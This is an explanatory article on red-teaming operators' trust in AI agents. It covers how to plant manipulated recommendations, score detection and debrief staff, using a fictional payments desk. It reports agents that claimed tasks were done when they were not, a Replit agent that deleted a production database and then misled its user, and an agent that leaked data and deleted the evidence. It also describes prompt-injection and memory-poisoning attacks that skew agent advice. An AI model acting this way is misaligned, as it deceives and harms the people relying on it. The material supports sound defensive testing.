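# Testing whether operators can spot manipulated recommendations from AI agents

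## What does it mean to red-team an operator's trust in an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes steps towards a goal, or recommends steps for a person to approve. Organisations use agents to screen job applications, rank security alerts, edit code and manage email. In many of these deployments, a person called the operator reviews the agent's recommendations before anything important happens, and can accept, change or reject them. This review protects the organisation only if the operator rejects the bad recommendations.

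The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. In computer security, it means attacking one's own organisation, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. To red-team an operator's trust in an AI agent, testers place manipulated recommendations among sound ones and record what the operator notices, does and reports. A manipulated recommendation is advice that someone has deliberately altered so that following it serves someone other than the operator's organisation. "Trust" here means how much advice the operator will act on without checking it. An operator who rejected everything would block every manipulation but also bring the work to a halt, so the aim is not to eliminate trust.

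Suppose an AI agent on a company's payments desk compares each supplier invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record. It then recommends releasing or holding the payment, with a line or two of reasons. An operator approves or overrules each recommendation, perhaps a hundred times a day, and nearly all of the advice is right. Then the agent recommends releasing £18,000 to a fraudster's bank account, giving the reason "bank details verified". An operator test shows whether the operator opens the supplier's real details, which are one click away.

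### Testing the agent and testing the person

Most security research on AI agents tests the agent itself. Testers give it hostile material, such as an email or web page with hidden instructions (prompt injection), and see whether its behaviour changes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, argue that this work treats the agent as the victim and leaves open how people fare once an attacker has turned the agent against them. They built a simulated workplace, HAT-Lab, in which 303 participants worked on realistic tasks with agents under attack. In one kind of task, participants had to choose the best job candidate while a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's advice. Only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks.

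An operator test therefore assumes that the agent has already been corrupted, whereas testers of a model want to know whether it can be. Testers of an operator can write the altered recommendation themselves without breaking into anything. The organisation needs both results, because a loss occurs only if an attacker corrupts the agent's advice and the operator approves it. If an attacker gets bad advice onto the operator's screen in one attempt out of 50, and the operator approves nine in ten of those recommendations, then 1.8% of attempts succeed. This estimate is rough, since the attacks that get past the agent's defences may also be the ones that people find most plausible.

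The nearest familiar exercise is the fake phishing email that many employers send to their staff, but Li and colleagues think the comparison is limited. People are wary of a message they did not ask for, whereas they gave the agent its task themselves, so their question shifts from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" The operator on the payments desk has to ask both, because the company employs the operator to check that payments are safe and also expects the queue to be empty by five o'clock. HAT-Lab's participants were there to finish a task, and the researchers avoided alerting them to a security test, so the 8.6% figure is better read as a warning about ordinary users than as an estimate of what a trained approver would catch.

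Researchers can also study people's susceptibility to deception without recruiting anyone. *OpenDeception*, a framework for evaluating deception in conversations between people and AI, criticises existing evaluations as largely "model-centric". It adds a component that estimates how susceptible a user is, and uses language models to simulate risky conversations, which are otherwise scarce. This is presumably much cheaper than an exercise with real staff, but it only predicts susceptibility, and an organisation that relies on particular operators needs to observe how susceptible they actually are.

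### Honest errors, tampering and agents that mislead

The payments desk can get bad advice from an agent in several ways. The agent may make a mistake, such as misreading a scanned invoice and recommending a payment of £8,100 instead of £1,800. An outsider may have tampered with something the agent reads or remembers, so that the agent works as usual but reaches the conclusion the attacker wants. Or the agent may itself mislead the operator, with no outsider involved, by giving a false account of what it has done.

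Agents have given false accounts of their actions in documented cases. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies of agents with access to tools, includes several in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted them. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that ran a command that deleted a production database, then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Neither account establishes why the agents behaved as they did. A false report can come from a mistake about the state of the system or from something closer to deception, and the operator sees the same report either way.

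The origin of a bad recommendation still matters to test designers. Mistakes cluster on inputs the agent handles poorly, such as smudged scans or unusual currencies, so an operator can learn where to look. An attacker, however, chooses which invoice to target and can supply a reason for the recommendation. The right response also differs. A misread scan calls for a correction and perhaps a note to the vendor, but after tampering, someone should review every payment the agent has recommended since the attacker got in.

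In a penetration test, an organisation authorises someone to break into its systems and show what an intruder could achieve. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026), a conceptual paper, extends the idea to attackers who influence what the AI does without breaking into anything. Most bad outputs do not meet its definition of a penetration, which requires that a realistic attacker had a feasible way to cause the failure and that the resulting behaviour defeated a purpose the organisation had defined in advance. On the payments desk, that purpose might be to send money only to accounts the supplier has confirmed.

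### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, or to miss what the automation did not flag. It is much older than AI agents, and researchers have documented it well in aviation.

Suppose the agent recommends paying an invoice whose bank account does not match the supplier's record, which is open on the same screen, and the operator approves it. This is an error of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice despite visible evidence against it. Now suppose the agent normally marks duplicate invoices in red but one day misses one. The operator stopped searching the ledger for duplicates months ago because the agent always found them, so the company pays twice. This is an error of omission, and it requires no false statement from the agent. An attacker could exploit either weakness, by showing the operator a false assurance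 or by suppressing a warning. An exercise that plants only false assurances will reveal little about how operators cope with missing warnings.

An operator's mistake should be called "bias" only when the operator could have known better. If the attacker has also changed the supplier's record, even the most careful operator will approve the payment, so a test built on that case measures nothing about the person. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list what a person needs for their confirmation to be worth something: independent evidence, a view of where the information came from, some understanding of how uncertain the output is, and enough time and authority to challenge it. Confirmation is weaker when the AI's output is the main basis for the judgement. A poor result may therefore reflect how the job is set up more than the operator's character, since even a sceptical person will miss things with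 only eight seconds for each invoice.

Asking operators how much they trust the agent can't replace a test. In Li and colleagues' study, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, which is hard to reconcile with how few noticed the attacks.

### Noticing, refusing and reporting

An operator who receives a manipulated recommendation has to notice that something is wrong with it, refuse it by rejecting or changing it, and report it to someone who can look into the cause. The operator can fail at any of these three steps.

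These can easily occur separately. An operator may notice that the account number looks unfamiliar but approve the payment anyway, because the supplier has already rung twice about the money and the agent's note lists the details as verified. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that participants' awareness of risk often did not lead them to protect themselves. Another operator may hold the payment, assume the mismatch is a glitch and move on to the next item in the queue. The company keeps its £18,000, but nobody checks the agent, and a colleague on the next shift gets the same advice about a different invoice.

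The payment system logs every refusal, and a security team can count the reports it receives, but testers have to ask or infer whether an operator noticed the manipulation. A refusal is weak evidence of noticing, because an operator might hold a fraudulent invoice for an unrelated reason, such as a missing purchase order. Approval is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the operator saw nothing wrong or had doubts but approved anyway. The difference matters because an operator who sees nothing wrong may need better evidence on the screen, while one who approves despite doubts may need a manager who tolerates late payments.

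### Who asks for such tests

The clearest statement of the risk comes from OWASP (2025), a non-profit community of security practitioners best known for its lists of common flaws in web software. Its December 2025 list of the ten most critical security risks for agents, which drew on more than 100 contributors, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" as the ninth entry. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the text that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe the risk: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". The tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", covers agents that depart from their intended goals and act on their own. The list thus separates attackers who exploit an operator's trust from agents that go wrong themselves, although the operator may see the same misleading sentence in either case.

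Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP work on agents, gives an illustrative example of the ninth entry, trust exploitation, that is very close to the payments desk. An attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, which distorts its check of the policy requirements. The assistant then says a supplier payment is safe because it has verified those requirements, and the finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. The evidence behind this entry is thinner than for some of the others. The launch text names a specific incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten risks, but not for trust exploitation. OWASP also lists the risk without demanding operator tests. Sotiropoulos recommends regular red-teaming against hidden instructions, cascading failures, unsafe code execution, rogue agents and tampered components, but does not mention testing the person who approves the payment.

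Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that carries extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. These abilities correspond fairly well to noticing and refusing, but the same paragraph has no separate item for reporting. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming it.

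Article 14 does not require a test with planted advice. But an operator who has been trained about automation bias, and is aware of it, can still approve the £18,000. If a company wants to show that its operators can override bad recommendations, it would be hard to find better evidence than a record of them doing so.

The duty is also not yet in force. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's proposal to change the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. A desk that pays supplier invoices would probably fall into neither group, so its managers would be following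 Article 14 by choice.

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and academic partners, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that human oversight gives attackers a new target and so must itself be secured. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that organisations should evaluate human review as a security control instead of assuming that it works, and they list testing human-AI decision loops under attack as an open research problem. In their view, nobody has settled how to run such tests or how to measure the manipulation of a person's attention and trust. It is also difficult to keep oversight effective when the AI system controls which evidence the person sees.

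Their own worked example shows how easily a test can leave out the operator. In it, an assistant summarises alerts and recommends how serious each one is for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intrusions. An attacker plants text that leads the assistant to play down a real intrusion. The criteria for failure include a lowered severity rating, evidence missing from the summary and a recommendation to close the case. They all concern the assistant's behaviour, not what the analyst does after reading the summary. To test the analyst, the testers would write the misleading summary themselves, present it along with some honest ones, and see which cases the analyst closed.

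## How is an exercise with planted bad advice designed?

In an operator test, a planted case is a bad recommendation for which the testers know the correct response, and a clean case is a sound recommendation included for comparison. Testers have to settle most of the design before the test starts, because careful scoring can rarely make up for a badly chosen case. One small study shows that an exercise can reveal a lot, but also that its design can easily make the result unclear.

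### Fifteen people and a corrupted chatbot

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 people who knew Windows but did not work in cybersecurity. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop to set up for working from home, along with a chatbot trained to give security advice. Participants had to choose a password, set up antivirus software, configure the firewall, and decide whether to encrypt the drive and how soon the screen should lock. The researchers told them the study was evaluating how useful the chatbot was.

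Participants talked to two chatbots through the same interface. Both were versions of Llama 3.2, an openly available language model, which the researchers had trained further on sample questions and answers. For the first three tasks, the chatbot was meant to give sound advice. For the last two, the system switched to one that recommended weak settings and gave plausible excuses for them, such as the claim that modern practice no longer requires long passwords. Participants changed the settings in a virtual machine, a simulated Windows computer inside the study's web page, which recorded their steps. After each task, they rated the chatbot's helpfulness and trustworthiness from one to five.

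Eight participants carried out all the bad advice and four carried out some of it. Nobody reported suspecting a deception before the researchers revealed it. Trust varied with the subject of the advice. In the corrupted screen-lock task, the chatbot told participants to switch the lock off or set the longest possible delay, and five of the six whom the researchers could classify distrusted it. On antivirus software, it recommended running several programs at once, which is poor practice but sounds like extra protection, and four of six trusted it.

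The most useful finding for a test designer is that participants did not always act on their opinion of the advice. On the corrupted tasks, the researchers classed participants as distrusting the chatbot 17 times and trusting it 11 times, mainly from their ratings. Yet participants used the bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 corrupted tasks. One complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet.

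The virtual machine is the best part of this design because it showed which settings people had changed. But technical faults and a power cut destroyed the recordings for three participants, so the researchers relied on questionnaires and comments for them. The totals are also inconsistent, because eight people who each followed two pieces of bad advice would account for all 16 tasks, leaving none for the four who followed some. The study supports the claim that most participants followed at least some bad advice, but it doesn't support a precise rate.

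The bad advice also always came last, so its effect can't be separated from that of tiredness or the trust built up over three good tasks. Because no sound advice followed the switch, a participant who had become suspicious of everything by the fourth task would look the same as one who could tell good advice from bad. The researchers rotated the tasks through five orders, but of the 15 participants, only six were due to receive each kind of bad advice.

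### Choosing the decision and describing the job

Testers should start from one harmful decision that the operator can prevent, because whether operators are "vigilant" is too vague to test. To find candidates, they can use the method of Ditz and colleagues, who drew a diagram of how data moves through a human oversight system, listed what needed protection, and looked for weaknesses using STRIDE, a standard checklist of security threats that includes tampering and impersonation. On the payments desk, this might identify fraudulent transfers, duplicate payments and suppressed warnings. The company might then choose to test the release of money to an account that the supplier has not confirmed, because such a payment is hard to recover.

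The testers then need to describe the operator's job as people actually do it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much of the research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks that differ from the real work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a template that could help to reduce this difference. It covers the overseer's skills, authority and responsibilities, along with the supporting tools, procedures and resources. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

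A tester on the payments desk could use this template while spending a day beside an operator. An operator who handles a hundred invoices in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. Company policy may allow the operator to phone a supplier, but a ten-minute call takes the time needed for more than two other invoices. The exercise should keep that time pressure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list workload and interface design among the factors that determine how strong human review is, so an exercise in a quiet room with no queue would test a different safeguard from the one the company relies on.

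### Writing planted and clean cases

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, sets out three steps that suit planted cases: establishing the correct answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy, and introducing one known change. The payments testers could take an old invoice that the accounts team has confirmed as genuine. They would keep the original and change the bank account on a copy so that it no longer matches the supplier's record. They would then write the agent's recommendation to release the payment, with the reason "bank details verified". If they also misspelled the supplier's name, they would not know which fault an operator had caught.

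They also need to agree in writing what counts as a correct response before they see any results. Here, that could mean holding the payment and reporting the mismatch to the security team. Phoning the supplier on the number already in the record would be a reasonable step towards that. Asking the agent to check again would not count, because the exercise assumes that an attacker has corrupted its advice. In practice, people do turn back to the same agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code, and some asked the same agent to handle the difficult cases or write the tests.

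Every planted case needs a clean case that resembles it. The best match for a fraudulent change of bank account is a supplier that really has changed banks and confirmed it. The agent's note should be the same in both cases. Without clean cases like this, an operator could catch all the fraud by holding every invoice with a new account, but would annoy many honest suppliers. Li and colleagues gave participants in their HAT-Lab study only tasks with attacks in them, so the study can't show how often the same people would have objected to sound advice.

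Clean cases can also have faults. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 65 planted defects and 69 controls meant to be free of defects. Depending on the model, the reviewers rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls, and most of their objections were to real weaknesses. In a study by Lit and colleagues, the "good" chatbot told one participant to leave the screen unlocked for up to 45 minutes. The participant thought this absurd and ignored it. Scoring that response as a false alarm would penalise good judgement.

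The astrophysics team also checked the reasons its main reviewer gave for rejecting the planted defects, and in 44 of 46 rejections the reason was the planted fault. Testers of human operators can do the same if the job already includes a box for reasons. Adding a box just for the exercise would change the job, since having to write a reason may make people look harder.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the supplied checks, or code that visibly failed them. The last kind of case is easy to overlook when designing an exercise. On the payments desk, it might be an invoice that the system has already marked as having no matching supplier. An operator who approves it may not have understood the task or may have stopped paying attention, and the testers should find out which before they interpret that person's results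 on subtler cases.

### The detectability check

Testers can learn something about an operator from a missed case only if the operator could have caught it. They therefore run a detectability check, in which experts review the whole set of cases with ample time and the same screen, tools and permissions as the operator. These experts did not write the cases and do not know which ones are planted. They decide what to do with each recommendation and point to the evidence for their decision. A planted case stays in the exercise only if the experts reject it for the right reason, using evidence the operator could also have reached.

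For the £18,000 invoice, a reviewer would open the supplier's record and see that the account numbers differ. If the attacker has changed the record too, the case would fail the check, so the testers should remove it from the operator's exercise. They should still tell the manager of the supplier database about it, since the company needs another defence against that attack.

Gaube and colleagues separate whether information is available from whether a person notices it and interprets it correctly. The detectability check establishes that the information is available, so the exercise can measure whether operators notice and interpret it. Gaube and colleagues also ask whether the person can intervene and whether the intervention is feasible. The reviewers should therefore use an ordinary operator's account to try to hold each planted payment. If the system lets only a manager hold urgent invoices,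 an operator's approval may reflect a lack of permission more than a lack of attention.

An expert reviewer's own knowledge can spoil this check. Lit and colleagues cut off internet access, so participants had no outside source for checking the chatbot's advice. In the firewall task, the corrupted version told them to open two network ports that a specialist would have questioned from memory. A participant who knew nothing about firewalls had little to go on except the chatbot. Reviewers should therefore have to cite something on the screen or in the tools, unless the job requires the knowledge they used. By that standard, some of the misses in the study reflect participants' prior knowledge of computer security more than how carefully they checked.

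Li and colleagues showed that their attacks worked reliably, but not that a careful participant could have found them. They ran each attack ten times on each of six language models, and success rates ranged from 93.3% to 98.9% across the models. In one scenario, the agent sent private information to an attacker and then deleted the messages that would have revealed it. In another, it added $10 to a competitor's fare. Whether a participant could catch either one depends on what else they could see, such as the reply before it was deleted or the competitor's real price. The study's 8.6% perception rate may therefore reflect both people who overlooked evidence and people who never had any.

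Cases that pass the check can still differ in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved the silent defect 8% of the time in one programming task and 75% in another, a difference their pilot had not revealed. A group that happened to receive the easier cases would look far more capable. Testers can record how long each reviewer needed and how many succeeded, then give every operator a similar mix of easy and hard cases. They can also ask the experts to review fresh cases of similar difficulty in the four minutes an operator usually has. If experts succeed with ample time but fail in four minutes, the company should probably look at the workload before it retrains anyone.

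Difficulty also depends on the technology and how it displays its output. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, found that stricter security settings produced fewer false matches but made the remaining ones harder for people to detect. Reviewers' success also differed between algorithms with comparable error rates. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a verbose list of an agent's steps. With a redesigned interface, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Testers should therefore repeat the detectability check whenever the vendor updates the agent or its interface.

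### The order of cases and the cover story

Operators should handle normal, reliable advice before the first planted case, so that the exercise tests their usual habits. Experienced staff already have those habits, but volunteers in a simulation need time to form them. Errors unrelated to the manipulation can also make operators suspicious for the wrong reason. In the pilot for the Waterloo and Guelph study, both chatbots gave incorrect directions for navigating Windows, and one of the three participants stopped trusting the chatbot altogether after poor directions followed by bad password advice. The researchers then trained both chatbots on correct directions.

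After the warm-up, testers should mix planted cases with clean ones and vary the order between operators. In the programming study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had that correct task in between, so the evidence is suggestive, but it is a good reason not to put an obvious fault right before a subtle one for every operator.

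A simulation for the payments desk might therefore have 80 invoices. The first 30 would be clean, and the remaining 50 would include five planted cases, in different positions for each operator. This is a much higher share of fraud than the desk would normally see, which may make operators more alert.

The cover story, the explanation operators receive for the session, should be believable and give them no special reason to look for manipulation. The payments team could hear that the company is evaluating its approval process, which is true but incomplete. (Whether an employer may withhold the rest, and what consent requires, are separate questions.) Questions asked during the session also need to fit the story. Lit and colleagues avoided the word "trust" in their pilot, then added a question about trustworthiness because it was a natural question about a new chatbot.

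Testers should also ask participants before the debrief whether they believed the story. *SusBench* (2025) added manipulative design features, known as dark patterns, to shopping websites and then asked 29 participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Twenty-five thought the features came from the websites, while four suspected the researchers. Testers should analyze results from suspicious participants separately, since those people may have been looking for tricks.

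It is safer to ask the neutral questions about every task before disclosing any manipulation. In HAT-Lab's sample questionnaire for a cover-letter task, participants answer whether they noticed anything unusual and, two questions later, learn that one letter contained manipulated content. Each participant completed three tasks, so if they answered similar questionnaires one after another, the first disclosure could have influenced their answers about the next task.

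A comparison can make the results much easier to interpret. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends running cases both with neutral instructions and with an explicit request to look for faults. If forewarned operators catch far more of the planted payments, they have the necessary skill but ordinary work does not prompt them to use it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while supervising an agent, which helps separate the difficulty of the manipulation from the effect of having an agent do the work.

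### Recording actions as well as answers

For each recommendation, the log should record which records the operator opened, how long they spent, what they decided and whether they reported a problem. Questionnaires can add what the operator noticed or thought. HAT-Lab recorded conversations, clicks and the agent's internal steps, but its 8.6% figure comes from participants who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, so it doesn't show what participants did.

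Detailed logs can show where a check broke down. Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects:

- In six, participants relied only on the compulsory automatic check.
- In 23, they did something more but kept it generic, such as running the supplied example again.
- In five, they investigated a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect.
- In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.
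- In four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Participants resolved the defect in the remaining 28. A simple count would have recorded 43 failures and hidden the differences between them.

The same differences would matter on the payments desk. One operator may never open the supplier's record, while another opens it but compares the address instead of the account number. A third may see the mismatch and assume that the record is out of date. A prompt to open the record would help only the first. Testers probably don't need elaborate sensors to detect these differences. In the programming study, neither gaze nor heart rate reliably indicated whether participants were checking effectively. Time was more informative, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they did not. A score based on such records would also need to include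 the false-alarm rate, because a high hit rate means little without it.

### Discussion, simulation or live work

Testers can present planted advice in three ways. In a discussion exercise, operators and managers talk through a written scenario. In a simulation, operators process cases in a copy of the system they normally use. Testers can also insert test cases into live work, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to baggage scans.

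| Format | What it can measure | Realism | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Whether people know their authority, the procedure and whom to tell. It can't measure detection, because the scenario reveals that the advice is bad. | Low. Nobody has a queue to clear. | People describe what they ought to do, and managers take false comfort from it. |
| Simulation | Detection, checking, refusal, reporting and false alarms, with cases of known difficulty. | Moderate to high, if the screen, tools and time limits match the job. | Operators know that someone is watching and may suspect a test. |
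| Insertion into live work | What happens to planted advice during an ordinary shift, including the effect of other safeguards and the time before someone acts. | Highest. | Planted advice could take effect, delay real work or distract staff from a real attack. |

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws to measure how well AI companies review the work of their own agents. One measure is the share of flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Another is the time from an agent's action to the fix, divided into the wait for a flag, the wait for a review and the wait for someone to act. In one of the paper's estimates, there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and people review 0.00005% to 0.0001% of them, or about 50. A planted flaw could easily go through such a system without anyone seeing it. Live tests therefore need to record whether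 the flaw reached the operator, or the operator will be blamed for a gap in the monitoring.

The payments company would do best to start with a discussion, which might reveal that nobody on the desk knows where to report a suspicious recommendation, a problem the company could fix in an afternoon. It could then run a simulation to measure detection safely, using cases that have passed the detectability check. Only after that should it consider a few live insertions, mainly to see whether operators behave the same way during routine work as they did in the simulation.

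### Stop conditions and debrief

The safest simulation can't reach the outside world. Lit and colleagues confined bad settings to the virtual machine and told participants not to use any password they used elsewhere. The payments desk could similarly work in a copy of its system with no connection to the bank. A live exercise needs a block after the operator's approval, so that a planted payment appears as approved on the screen but no money leaves. The testers should prove that the block works before they plant anything.

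Someone outside the desk should hold the list of planted cases and have the authority to end the exercise. Written stop conditions should end it if a planted payment gets past the block, a real fraud alert arrives, or a report is about to trigger action against a genuine supplier. When an operator reports a planted case, the security team can take it over as it would a real one, without announcing the test to the whole office. At the end of the shift, the testers remove every altered record and anything the agent has stored from it. Otherwise the false bank account could reappear in next month's payment run, after the block is removed.

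In the debrief, the testers explain what they planted and why. Lit and colleagues told participants about the two chatbots and presented the correct advice for all five tasks. This correction was important because someone might otherwise have left believing that a three-letter password was good practice. The researchers then asked participants to sign the real consent form. Anyone who withdrew at that point would still receive full payment, and the researchers would delete their data.

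On the payments desk, a useful debrief would return to the £18,000 invoice and show each operator the two account numbers side by side. It would also cover any clean payments they held by mistake. The company should debrief operators only after every shift has taken part, because they will talk about the exercise. In the programming study, participants saw their results halfway through, and one said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check the second round more thoroughly. If the company repeats the exercise, it will need new planted cases, which the experts will also have to check.

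## Which measurements show that an operator can tell manipulated advice from sound advice?

The two basic scores are the hit rate, which is the share of planted cases an operator rejects or flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean cases they reject or flag. Signal detection theory is a standard way to combine them. It gives separate measures of how well operators can tell planted cases from clean ones and how readily they raise an alarm.

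Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study people who oversee AI. Researchers also use it to measure how well people detect deliberate deception. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, participants rated 40 emails on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". The researchers counted either of the two suspicious ratings as a hit if the email was phishing. The participants knew that some emails were phishing, whereas operators in a realistic exercise would not know that some advice was manipulated.

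### Two operators and 200 recommendations

Suppose two operators on the payments desk each review the same 200 recommendations to release a payment. Of these, 40 are planted and 160 are clean. Flagging a planted case is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Flagging a clean case is a false alarm, and approving it is a correct acceptance.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 36 |
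| Misses | 12 | 4 |
| False alarms | 16 | 51 |
| Correct acceptances | 144 | 109 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 32% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.38 | −0.41 |

B caught eight more planted cases than A but also held 35 more sound payments. The counts alone don't show whether B is better at recognising bad advice or just more inclined to hold any payment.

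Signal detection theory assumes that each invoice raises some degree of suspicion in the operator, who flags it if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Planted cases tend to raise more suspicion than clean ones, but the levels overlap because a clean invoice can also look odd, for instance when a supplier really has changed banks. Sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for planted cases and the average for clean cases. The criterion, c, describes where the operator has set the threshold.

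Testers can't observe suspicion directly, but they can infer it from the two rates if they assume that suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of case and that the two curves are equally wide. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1.28 for 10%. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% counts for more than four times as much as going from 50% to 59%, because the last few cases are the hardest to get right.

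A flagged 10% of the clean cases, so A's threshold must be 1.282 standard deviations above the middle of the clean curve. A also flagged 70% of the planted cases, which puts the same threshold 0.524 below the middle of the planted curve. The two middles are therefore about 1.81 apart. In general:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion is the distance from the threshold to the point midway between the two curves. For A, that midpoint is at 0.90 and the threshold is at 1.28, so c is 0.38. The general formula is:

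c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

When c is zero, the operator misses planted cases at the same rate as they flag clean ones. A's positive value means A needs a lot of evidence before rejecting advice, while B's negative value means B needs little. Their d' values are almost the same, so by this measure B catches more planted cases only because B rejects more advice overall.

If the company wants A to catch as many planted cases as B, it could probably ask A to be stricter and accept the extra delays. To catch more cases without more delays, it needs to raise d', perhaps by showing the supplier's confirmed account number next to the one on the invoice.

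### What the false alarms would cost

The same two rates give a rough estimate of the workload on the live desk. If one recommendation in 1,000 is manipulated and A performs as in the exercise, then out of every 1,000 recommendations A would catch 0.7 manipulated ones on average and hold about 100 clean ones, or about 143 false alarms for each true catch. Fewer than one in a hundred of A's holds would be correct, compared with 28 of 44 in the exercise.

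B would raise about 354 false alarms for each catch. Over 10,000 recommendations, B would catch about two more manipulated payments than A and hold nearly 2,200 more clean ones. If every hold leads to a ten-minute phone call, the company would spend about 180 hours on the phone for each extra catch. Whether that is worth it to save £18,000 depends on wages and on how suppliers react to late payments, so the company can't choose between the operators using d' alone. The estimate assumes that operators behave the same way when manipulation is rare, which they may not.

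A hit rate can look good even when people barely distinguish good advice from bad. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets in which people received AI advice on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was a deepfake. When the AI contradicted them, people kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right and 66% of cases where they were wrong. Treating these averages as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d' of only about 0.43. People mostly kept their own answer whether it was right or wrong, which protected them when the AI was wrong.

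Berger and colleagues label the outcomes the other way round, so that following correct advice is a hit. Swapping the labels leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c. A positive c in their study means people are reluctant to take advice, whereas on the payments desk it means they are reluctant to reject it. Anyone comparing c across studies has to check what each study counts as a hit.

### Accuracy and agreement

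*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of people's final decisions. Accuracy mostly reflects how often people give the answer that is right for the more common kind of case. In the payments exercise, A is right in 86% of cases and B in 72.5%, but an operator who approved everything without looking would be right in 80%. On a live desk where one recommendation in 1,000 is manipulated, that operator would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with about 90% for A.

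Eight of the studies measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. Operator A agrees with the agent in 78% of cases and catches 28 planted cases. An operator who held 44 invoices at random would have the same agreement rate but would catch only about nine.

Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) are much closer to what a tester needs, because they correspond to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. However, 13 of the studies measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. Without both measures, a tester can't tell whether an operator has learned to spot bad advice or has started to reject everything.

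Some researchers ask people to decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They then count how often people who started with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong, and how often people who started with the wrong answer switch when the advice is right. Raees and Papangelis call these measures relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. The measures usefully exclude cases where the person and the AI happened to agree. But an operator on the payments desk sees the agent's recommendation from the start. Asking for an independent decision first would make operators examine each invoice before the agent could influence them, so the exercise would test a different and probably safer procedure.

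### Trust, confidence and time

Trust ratings are easy to collect and have some connection with behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more were also more likely to follow its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice. People with higher trust also used the underlying evidence less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low rating may therefore go with better checking, but the rating doesn't show whether the checking found anything.

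Distrust can be scored as if it were detection. In the laptop-chatbot study by Lit and colleagues, participants distrusted the bad chatbot in 17 of 28 responses (61%) and the good one in 8 of 42 (19%), which gives a rough d' of 1.15. Five of the eight "false alarms" came from the screen-lock task, where some of the good chatbot's advice was questionable. Without that task, d' rises to about 1.5. Participants' opinions of the chatbot therefore depended on the quality of its advice.

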